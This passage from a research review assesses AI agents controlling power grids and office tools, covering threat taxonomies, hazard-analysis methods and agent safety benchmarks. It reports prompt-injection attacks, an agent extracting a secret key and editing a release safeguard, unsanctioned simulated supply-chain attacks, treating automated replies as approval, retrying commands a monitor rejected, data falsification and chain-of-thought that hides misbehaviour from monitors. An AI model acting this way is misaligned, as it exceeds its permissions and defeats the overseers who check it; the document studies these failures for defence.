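An incomplete log makes the other nine threats hard to diagnose, though it injures nobody by itself. If the log contains a command but not the reading the agent based it on, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent used a stale observation or planned badly. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current software for building agents does not consistently produce the records companies need to monitor those agents.

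The table gives one way for an attacker to bring about each threat and one or two ways to discover it.

| Threat | How an attacker could cause it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False or stale observation | Replay old meter readings | Time stamps and a second, independent sensor |
| Misread goal | Hide an instruction in a document the agent reads | A restatement of the goal and its limits, for the operator to confirm before planning |
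| Infeasible plan | Falsify how much energy a battery holds | A simulation of the whole plan over time |
| Wrong tool or wrong arguments | Rewrite a tool's description | Unit and range checks outside the model, and comparison with the approved description |
| Poisoned or lost memory | Plant a false note in an email | A recorded source for every memory, and regular comparison with official records |
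| False reports between agents | Pose as another agent | A reading from the equipment itself, and cryptographic proof of identity |
| Validator that shares the error | Corrupt a database that planner and checker both use | Deliberately faulty plans, to see how many the checker passes |
| Irreversible action | Split the action into harmless-looking steps | A rehearsal in simulation before the command goes out |
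| Missed alarm | Flood the channel with false alarms | Test alarms at random times |
| Incomplete log | Delete entries | An attempt to reconstruct a past episode from the log alone |

### Three published taxonomies

Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes, sorted by whether they concern security or safety and whether they are new with agents or already affected other AI systems. They interviewed developers, reviewed code, attacked existing systems and considered designs not yet built, so the list rests mainly on expert judgement, with some testing. Microsoft itself later described this first edition as largely forward-looking.

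The 2026 update has a firmer basis because its seven new categories come from the year of attacks on working systems. They include compromised suppliers, visual attacks, false claims of authority between agents, and the contamination of a long session by something planted early on. Another is disclosure, where an agent reveals the names of its tools or the rules that trigger human approval. The red team often obtained these details just by asking, and used them to prepare many of its most damaging attacks. These results show what skilled attackers can do to real systems, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when nobody is attacking.

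OWASP, a community that ranks software security risks, published its newest list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the ten entries as a response to real incidents. Their announcement names a case for six of them: hijacked goals, tool misuse, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and rogue agents. It names none for abuse of credentials, insecure messages between agents, misplaced human trust or cascading failures. A grid engineer would probably worry most about cascading failures.

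Even a named case may be a vulnerability rather than an accident. EchoLeak, the example for hijacked goals, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose private data. Qi and colleagues mention the public report and the patch, but they don't mention any victims.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) is written for companies that deploy agents. The framework, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, combines expert analysis with a case study of an AI research assistant that writes reports. The accompanying dataset records 10,796 runs of that assistant, most of them under simulated attack, and includes no data from real incidents.

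Ghosh and colleagues define safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether an attack or an unintentional error causes them. This is closer to how a plant engineer thinks, because a line overheats in the same way whatever caused the overload. Bryan and colleagues instead classify a hallucinated melting point as a safety problem and a poisoned memory as a security problem, although either could ruin the same furnace.

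The three taxonomies have many threats in common, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and tool misuse, but they were not developed independently. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy refers to earlier OWASP work and NVIDIA's framework draws heavily on an OWASP guide. Two leaders of Microsoft's red team also reviewed the OWASP list.

None of Microsoft's original 27 modes, its seven additions or OWASP's ten titles is specifically about an outdated reading, a physically impossible plan or an ignored alarm. Microsoft's list does include romantic attachment to an agent and biased scheduling of meetings. These choices are reasonable for office software, which is what most agents are. Microsoft's update still lists interaction with the physical environment as a capability that agents don't yet have at scale. For a power grid or a robot, the published lists are a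 good starting point for identifying attacks, but they cover timing and physics poorly.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

Safety engineers already have methods for finding hazards of timing and physics. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, analysts start from the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it. Leveson sees accidents as the result of interactions among equipment, people and organisations, even when no part has malfunctioned. Kasneci and Kasneci take the same view of AI systems.

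The analysis has four steps. The team first states the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. For each command, it identifies when giving it or failing to give it would create a hazard. Finally, it looks for reasons a person or program might give or withhold the command in those situations.

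Two parallel power lines, A and B, are each rated at 100 MW. An operator has asked an agent to disconnect B for repairs as soon as the load is low enough. The agent's latest reading is an hour old and shows 30 MW on each line, so it concludes that A can carry all 60 MW and disconnects B. But the load has doubled since then. Each line was carrying 60 MW, so A now carries 120 MW, 20% above its rating.

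STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the command that opens line B.

| Unsafe control action | In the two-line example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | B has sagged onto a tree, but the agent's old data show a healthy line, and it leaves B connected |
| Given when harmful | The agent opens B while each line carries 60 MW, which puts 120 MW on A |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | A battery at the receiving end could supply 25 MW and keep A at 95 MW, but the agent opens B first and starts the battery afterwards |
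| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent reconnects B while the crew is still working, or keeps it open until the morning peak pushes A above 100 MW |

The accident belongs in the second row, but a rule written only for that row would not cover the threats in the other rows. For instance, a rule against opening loaded lines would prevent the overload, but it would also stop the agent from disconnecting a line that has hit a tree.

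In the last step of the analysis, the team asks why the agent would open B at the wrong time. The answer here is that its picture of the grid had fallen behind the grid itself. The team can turn this into a rule with numbers in it. If the total load was F when the agent last read it, the reading is a minutes old, and demand can grow by at most r MW per minute, then opening B is safe only if

F + r × a ≤ 100

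With F at 60 MW and r at 1 MW per minute, the reading is usable for 40 minutes, but the agent relied on it after 60 minutes. The repair must also fit within those 40 minutes, because demand can keep rising while B is out. If the repair takes 30 minutes, the reading can be at most 10 minutes old when the agent opens the line. A few lines of ordinary software can check this before passing on the command, without any information about the agent's reasoning.

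### Starting from the components

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. The team lists the components and asks how each could fail. A breaker might stick, a meter might freeze, or a data link might drop out. The team then traces the effects of each failure on the rest of the system. In many versions, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. If a stuck breaker scores 8, 3 and 2, its total is 48. If a frozen meter scores 7, 4 and 8, its total is 224, so the team addresses the meter first.

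In the two-line accident, no component was broken. The meter had been right an hour earlier, the breaker opened when it received the command, and the agent's arithmetic was correct. An FMEA would have found the problem only if the analyst had listed "reading out of date" as a failure of the data link, which a good analyst might well do. But the overload also required a particular load and a command at a particular moment, and an analyst working from a list of parts has no special reason to look for that combination. Bryan and colleagues built Microsoft's taxonomy with FMEA, which may be one reason so few of its entries concern timing.

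FMEA is better at finding the jammed switch, and a plant with failure records for its breakers can replace the frequency score with a real number. STPA yields no frequencies, and it depends on a list of commands, which is awkward for agents. An agent with 20 tools can carry out a five-step plan in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences, too many for a team to examine. But perhaps only three of those tools send commands to equipment. With STPA's four types of unsafe action, that leaves twelve combinations to consider under various operating conditions, however the agent arrives at the command. This works as long as the list of tools is fixed. If the agent can install plug-ins or write code that reaches the control system directly, it can send commands that the analysis didn't cover.

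### Which threats come first

No operator can guard equally well against everything in the catalogue. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, notes that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. In its framework, the monitoring an agent needs depends on three factors: the stakes, whether its actions can be undone, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. The framework classes changes to critical system operations as high stakes and document summaries as low. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. Affordances are greatest in agents that choose and combine their own tools and keep memory between sessions.

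These examples come from digital systems. With physical equipment, whether an action can be reversed depends on how much time has passed. An agent that opens line B can undo this only until line A sags into something or trips, which may take only minutes. In that case, an alarm that reaches the operator after an hour is too late to help.

The table applies the three factors to an agent that controls breakers and a battery without human approval, with the most urgent threat at the top.

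| Threat | Stakes | Can it be undone? | Reach involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost memory: the agent energises a line while a crew is working on it | Death | No | Breakers |
| Stale observation: it opens one of two loaded lines | Overload, perhaps a blackout | For a few minutes | Breakers |
| False report: it tells a neighbouring control room that a line is back in service | The neighbour relies on capacity that does not exist | Only by a correction that arrives in time | Outside messages |
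| Infeasible plan: the battery runs out at half past eight | A shortage late in the evening | Yes, if somebody notices beforehand | Battery |
| Wrong argument in a simulation | Wasted time | Yes | Copy of the network |

A reader could reasonably swap the second and third rows, because the factors include no rule for weighing a severe but briefly reversible event against a milder one that is harder to reverse. A threat's rank also depends on the agent's job. Lost memory ranks first here because the agent can close breakers. It would rank near the bottom for an agent that only summarises shift reports, provided nobody relied on the summaries to find out where the crews were.

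Reach is the easiest factor for an engineer to change. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk actions wait for a person who sees the evidence, and high-risk actions need confirmation through an independent channel, such as a telephone call to the repair crew's foreman. Microsoft likewise wants approval requirements to become stricter as actions become harder to reverse and affect more of the system. Both proposals assume that somebody has classified the actions correctly beforehand, but the same action, such as opening line B, might be low-risk at four in the morning and high-risk at seven.

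### How often

A catalogue can also be incomplete. Microsoft added seven categories to its catalogue after little more than a year. Srikumar points out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they cannot predict.

Even a complete catalogue would not give an engineer the likelihoods needed to calculate risk. The three factors in the ranking cover only severity and the chances of limiting the damage, so the ranking would place a disaster that happens once in a thousand years above a costly nuisance that happens every week. Microsoft's update reports that its red team bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" and observed prompt injection at "high frequency", but it gives no counts. Those frequencies also come from specialists who were trying to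 make the systems fail. Kasneci and Kasneci state that they do not estimate prevalence.

OWASP now uses incident data in a separate list, which covers language-model applications in general. Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026* reports that an expert vote carries three-quarters of the ranking's weight and incident data one-quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them by machine. Careless handling of a model's output dropped from fifth place to tenth in this edition. The project's leaders attribute such shifts in general to differences between the experts' opinions and the data.

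Incident counts can correct a ranking based on opinion, but, like fault records, they don't give a rate unless we also know how much the agents were used. Fifty overloads from stale readings in a year would be alarming with a hundred agents operating breakers, but far less so with a million.

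## Controlled tests of tool misuse

In a controlled test, the experimenter knows exactly how much work the agents did and decides who, if anyone, is trying to cause harm. For example, an office agent that pays invoices can be tested in three ways. In an honest task with no attacker, a clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier, and the address book contains two suppliers with nearly the same name. In an honest task with hostile content, the clerk makes the same request, but the invoice includes an instruction to send the money elsewhere. In a harmful request, the clerk is a fraudster who asks the agent to pay an invoice he forged.

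The money can end up in the wrong account under any of these conditions, but a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. An agent that refuses every forged invoice may still confuse two suppliers. The honest task with no attacker is probably the most relevant condition for an agent in a control room that only trusted staff can reach.

### How a test environment works

The experimenter gives the agent descriptions of its tools, as a company would, but simulates the tools themselves. The simulation can be ordinary software, such as a small database of accounts with a payment tool that changes the balances. This keeps the environment consistent, but somebody has to program every tool. Alternatively, a second language model can read each call and invent a plausible reply. This makes it easy to create hundreds of scenarios, though the replies may contradict each other.

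Next, the experimenter adds the difficulty, which might be a duplicate name, a tool that returns an error or an instruction inside a document. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The experimenter then checks separately whether the supplier received the money and whether anyone else did. In a programmed environment, a few lines of code can compare the balances before and after. For harms that balances don't show, like a misleading email, another language model usually reads and judges the record, and researchers check a sample by hand.

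Both checks are necessary because an agent that does nothing is safe, and an incompetent agent may look safe because it also fails at the attacker's task.

### Four early benchmarks

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system in which a language model simulates the tools an agent uses. Its 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools and gave agents well-intentioned requests that left out important information. Even the safest agent failed in a potentially severe way in 23.9% of cases, according to an automatic judge. But human reviewers thought only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could happen in reality.

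AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests how agents handle legitimate tasks when they encounter hostile content. The agents use programmed tools for jobs such as email and banking, and the benchmark combines 97 tasks with planted instructions to make 629 security cases. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

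AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. An agent gets a high harm score only if it carries out the steps competently, because an agent that agrees to help but then fails does less damage. Leading models complied with many of the requests without a jailbreak.

*Agent Security Bench* (Hanrong Zhang and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of attacks to include poisoned memories and tampering with tools. It has more than 400 tools, and the most effective kind of attack succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. This doesn't contradict AgentDojo's 25%, because success rates depend on the attacks, tasks and models used, which all differed between the two benchmarks.

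### Completion under policy

Separate scores for completion and harm don't establish which agent is better when one finishes more tasks and the other breaks fewer rules. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of agents that operate websites, Levy and colleagues (2024) proposed a single measure called completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any applicable rule. For the three agents tested, average completion under policy was less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

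The table shows how this can change a ranking, using imaginary results for two agents with 100 tasks each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 80 | 68 |
| Completed, but broke a rule | 24 | 4 |
| Completed under policy | 56 | 64 |
| Failed and broke a rule | 2 | 25 |
| All runs with a broken rule | 26 | 29 |

Agent A finishes more tasks, but agent B scores higher on completion under policy, 64 to 56. B also breaks rules in more runs than A, mostly in tasks that it fails. Harmless and disastrous failures both score zero on completion under policy. An agent that fails to relieve an overloaded line and blacks out a hospital in the process would score the same as one that gives up and calls the operator. Anyone testing an agent for a power grid therefore also needs to know how often it breaks rules, which the last row shows.

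### Honest tasks on current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the agents worked with simulated email, project management and sales software. OpenAI gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but always left a safe way to finish the task. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use. The published comparison lists only the harmful outcomes, so one cannot calculate completion under policy from it.

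In another test, closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model produce a new one with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra edited a safeguard that was blocking a release.

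Astra overreached in about one task in 1,600. At one task an hour, that is about 60 times the maximum rate of dangerous equipment failures allowed under SIL 1, although overreach in a software project is not equivalent to such a failure.

The comparison with Sol may also make Astra look better behaved than it is. The monitor flagged misbehaviour based on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

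### Hostile content and harmful requests

Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. But most of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

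The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, computer use and other tools. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, Astra's figure would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. If attacks instead always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5%. Finding the weak scenarios and closing them off would make sense for an operator only in the second case, because in the first all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

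OpenAI's own injection test showed a larger improvement. Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer, compared with about three times rarer in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. But Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, and an attacker who could practise on Astra might do better.

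Injected text can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. All these tests used digital content, but a robot's camera can also pick up an injected instruction from a sign.

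OpenAI tests Astra on harmful requests without the filters used in the finished product. It counts a defence as successful only if the model withstands every attempt in a series, and it reports that Astra improved on earlier models. The tests cover hostile users but not well-meaning users whose requests the agent misunderstands.

### An attack that nobody requested

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that, in simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment. Nobody had asked it to, and no hostile text had steered it. The full report is *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

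The agent was assigned a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string. Its instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. The list did not include the internet, but internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In the main test, the agent started from a summary of many failed attempts, as if it had already been working for hours. The researchers generated 100 such scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Other language models simulated every tool, so no action could reach a real system. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate filters that would probably have blocked much of what the agent then did.

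In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the target depends on. In a typical severe run, Astra noticed that the practice computer seemed to use a real open-source program. It then prepared a malicious addition, set up an account under a false identity, and asked the program's maintainer to accept the change. Astra reached the last stage, delivering the harmful code, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol got that far in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these figures as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues also count attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Longer runs might have produced a higher rate, because many runs stalled when the agent could not get through the sign-up for an account.

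For some follow-up experiments, the researchers used the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved in early testing. Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs on these scenarios. They do not account for the headline figure on their own, because even if it includes them, Astra must have reached that stage in about 27% of runs on the other ninety.

Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of the ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. Since no person was present, the test software always replied "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The reply is a standard feature of the test software. An engineer could easily build the same flaw into a real control system. For example, if a request for approval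 times out and the software answers with a generic "continue", the agent may take this as consent.

OpenAI's tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one, the company gave them very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. Both this test and AISI's tempt an agent stuck on its assigned problem with a target outside its assignment, but OpenAI's target was part of the test equipment, while AISI's was on the simulated internet. OpenAI had also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, and the resulting restraint may not extend equally to every setting. Whatever the explanation, a buyer who saw only one of the tests could draw the wrong conclusion about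 which model is safer.

### What limits on permission achieve

The easiest limit to add is another sentence in the instructions. When Souly and colleagues added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra reached the last stage in 4 of 49 runs (about one in twelve), down from 26 of 50.

OpenAI tried something similar in its office tests, giving the agent a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. This cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate changed little, from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). Written rules seem to help most with models that often cause unintended outcomes without them. They also rely on the model to follow them, which is uncertain.

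Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in AgentDojo, in which the agent chose its tools before reading any outside content and then lost access to the rest. Attacks succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The method can't block attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task, which was the case in 17% of the tests. For example, an agent assigned to open breakers would still have access to them during an attack.

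Typed arguments restrict the values a tool accepts, for example to a number of megawatts within a given range or an account on an approved list. They would stop an agent from entering kilowatts as megawatts if the result fell outside the range. They cannot ensure that 20 MW is the right amount or that an approved supplier is the one the clerk meant. None of the four early benchmarks isolates their effect.

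Keeping authorization outside the model goes further. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that the model should only suggest actions. Separate software should decide whether to allow them, refuse if it is unclear where an instruction came from, and record which rule permitted each action. Debenedetti and colleagues built a similar system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. Another reads outside content but has no tools and can return only values of a specified type. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks it against the rules before every tool call.

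CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an unprotected system completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as much input and output text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Seven percentage points is a small loss for an office, and probably for a control room too if a person can take over the tasks that the agent can't finish. But the guarantees cover only instructions hidden in content. A false meter reading can still get through if it has the right data type, and the planning model can still make mistakes of its own that break no rule.

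An outside check must also hold up when the agent tries to get around it. In OpenAI's coding software, a second model can reject risky commands and tell the agent not to try anything similar. In simulated cases where the second model had just rejected a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time, usually by repeating much the same command. Sol also exploited gaps in a badly configured check in 0.3% of cases, while Astra did neither.

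Ghosh and colleagues ran their security attacks on NVIDIA's research assistant 2,596 times without defences and 2,600 times with them, which allows a direct comparison of attack success. Measuring how often the defences interfere with legitimate work requires benign tasks, but only 400 of their 10,796 runs were benign, so the data are much less informative on that question.

### When the model recognizes the test

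A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing is at stake. Either change would distort the result. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes justified its attacks by saying that the targets were simulated. Souly and colleagues call this the main limitation of their findings.

Astra's remarks that its targets were simulated may have been excuses for its attacks rather than causes, which is a reason not to dismiss the behaviour. It often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked after calling a target probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. For instance, it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake.

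In an earlier version of the test, described in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate of the most severe behaviour was 29%. If Astra had attacked mainly because it saw through the simulation, the rate should have fallen. The comparison is rough because other details may also have changed. Unsanctioned behaviour also occurs outside simulations. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 such events in a separate test with live internet access, two of them involving Sol.

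The same problem affects the reassuring results. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the original 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. Yet Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This rules out test awareness stated in the reasoning as the explanation for the gap, but the models may have suspected a test without writing it down.

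Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples expressed awareness of being evaluated, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

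Running real software in an isolated network avoids the contradictory replies a simulator can give, but these networks can also have faults. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later hacking test in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company in every completed run. A misconfigured router had let the agent pose as a machine inside the network, which gave it a better starting position than AISI intended. The simulated company also had no security staff to notice the intrusion.

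## Controlled tests in power grids, networks and computing centres

An office agent usually cannot calculate the effects of its actions, but a grid agent can do so with a power-flow solver. Al-Refai and colleagues found that grounding agents in solver results is central to several recent designs. These include GridMind and X-GridAgent, which analyse power grids through conversation, and PowerChain, which automates studies of distribution grids (the local networks that deliver power to customers). Such agents rarely fail at the arithmetic, but it is harder to tell whether they requested the right calculation and used true data.

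Four studies describe their tests in enough detail to examine that question. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) had agents schedule generators and look for critical lines. Zhang and colleagues had Grid-Agent correct line overloads and out-of-range voltages. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) had agents search for the most dangerous pairs of failures. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) gave agents and their safety checks false data.

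| Study | Simulated network | Language models | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Mainly 118 nodes | Six | Five timed runs on the 118-node network |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, 30 and 69 nodes | Six | Seven scenarios, number of runs not stated |
| Mylonas and colleagues | 39 nodes | Four | Eight operating points per model |
| Xia | 123 nodes | Three | 1,500 runs in the main trial with agents |

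None of the four involved live equipment. PowerChain uses data from real utilities, and another system, DrAgent, examines instrument records of real disturbances, but both analyse data rather than operate equipment.

### The right answer to which question?

In the first GridMind task, the agent had to find the cheapest way to run the generators while keeping voltages and flows within limits. All six models succeeded every time on the 118-node network. The result is encouraging but modest, because the model only had to recognise the request and name the network, and the solver calculated the answer.

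In the second task, the models had to name the five lines whose failure would cause the most trouble. Five of the six models named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the lines with another and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stresses that the others missed. But the solver always returns the same overload for the same network and outage, so GPT-5 Mini must have sent it different input or misread the output. The network has only 186 lines and transformers, so a short program could have found the correct answer by simulating every outage and sorting the results.

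In a printed example, GridMind's solver reported that it had found a solution, although customers were using 4,242 MW and generators were producing only 3,868 MW, a gap of about 9% of demand. GridMind is designed to start a recovery procedure if power is out of balance by more than 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on the usual base for this network. Instead, its automatic check rated the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the agent went on to simulate all 186 outages. It did tell the user about the gap and advised checking the data before relying on fine margins.

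The cause was probably harmless. The test network has 54 generators and the log shows 53, so the total may have left out the one that balances the system, but the agent's checks did not establish this. In the same example, no line was overloaded in any of the 186 outages, although the paper's table gives a line loading of 137% for a network of the same name. The line ratings or the loads must have differed between the two.

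An agent can make this kind of mistake with the network, the limits or the outage. It might load yesterday's switch positions, apply a line's winter rating in July, or simulate the loss of line 45 when the operator asked about line 54. The solver will calculate correctly from each of these wrong inputs. Software that repairs badly formatted tool calls, as DrAgent does, cannot catch these errors either, because a call that names the wrong line is still correctly formatted.

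### Knowing where to look

When there are too many cases to simulate, the agent must also choose which ones to simulate. The network used by Mylonas and colleagues has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, giving 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs of failures. The agents could run the exact simulation on only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 they considered worst. The table shows how many of the actual 20 worst pairs each method both simulated and submitted, on average.

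| Method | Share of the worst 20 |
|---|---|
| Script: simulate pairs of lines that already carry heavy loads | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Script: simulate pairs picked by a quick estimate of flows after the outage | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best method, ranking pairs by existing load, was available as a tool to every agent, including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would have scored 52% if it had simulated the first 80 pairs on that list. Qwen3.5 in effect chose the top pairs from the other list and did no better than chance. Solver grounding worked as intended, since every flow in these reports came from an exact calculation, but most of the dangerous pairs were still missing.

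Command-R failed differently, submitting a report in only one of its eight runs even though it came across 13% of the worst pairs. In a control room, an agent that behaved this way could leave operators unaware of dangers it had found.

GPT-5.5's results varied widely between the eight operating points, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so its average is a rough guide. The simulation leaves out voltage problems. None of the language models used the tool that changes generator output to reduce the danger, although a simple script used it to cut the severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

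Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from an agent's report. In this test, the rate cannot fall below 62%, because 52 pairs count as dangerous and the report can list only 20. Anyone setting a safety threshold for this rate should first check what a perfect agent would score.

### A sound end state and an unsafe route

Grid-Agent changes the network instead of only analysing it. Its seven test scenarios included an isolated part of a grid and a network with 29 simultaneous violations. It resolved every scenario with four of the six models. With the two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, it succeeded 63% and 44% of the time. Running each scenario once could not produce either figure, so Zhang and colleagues presumably ran at least some scenarios more than once. Even if they ran each one five times, 35 successes out of 35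 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%.

Only 3% of GPT-4.1 nano's actions cut customers' supply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains some of its failures, since a few scenarios could not be solved without such cuts. The model had followed the instruction to treat supply cuts as a last resort, perhaps too strictly.

Before each action, Grid-Agent checks that the tool call is valid and that the solver can still find a solution. It also validates the finished plan and rolls back failed plans. All of this happens in a sandbox, a copy of the network where mistakes do no harm.

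A badly overloaded network can pass the first of these checks, because a solver can usually still find a solution, which then shows the overload. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* reports a test that measured feasibility and violations separately. A language model had one attempt to repair each of 39 failure scenarios on three simulated networks. The published percentages correspond to 29 cases in which the result was feasible, 17 in which there were fewer violations than before, and only 3 in which no violations remained. This test was the baseline for an agent that can diagnose, repair and verify repeatedly, so it shows why repeated attempts are needed but does not measure how well they work.

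There is less evidence for the loop itself. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project from GridMind, studies whether new equipment can safely connect to a grid. Its agent passed 49 of 56 self-correction scenarios. These were regression tests, which developers rerun as they change the software, so the score may be a better measure of how the agent handles familiar mistakes than new ones.

A test that checks only the end state can miss an overload that occurs along the way. Suppose two lines rated at 50 MW each supply a town that uses 90 MW, and an agent wants to replace one of them with a spare. If it connects the spare first, three lines carry 30 MW each, and after it disconnects the old line, the remaining two carry 45 MW each. If it disconnects the old line first, the other line is overloaded with all 90 MW until the spare is connected. Both plans end in the same state, so the test approves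 both. Five separate switching actions can be carried out in 120 different orders, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

Grid-Agent already analyses the network after every action, but it uses the result only to check whether the problem is solved and it can stop. With little extra calculation, it could also reject any plan that breaks a limit at an intermediate step. This check would still miss anything that happens in the seconds between steady states, because an ordinary power-flow solver does not simulate them.

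The test is also easier than a real problem in two ways. The agent can instantly place a battery at a node of its choice, although installing one on a real grid takes months. The equations limit how much power a battery delivers but not how much energy it holds, so a plan would pass even if it emptied the battery before the end of the evening peak. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between checking that a result is feasible and assuring that the agent cannot take an unsafe step. They want software to check the preconditions of each tool call, and a clear separation between permission to advise and permission to operate equipment.

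### When the agent and its checker share the data

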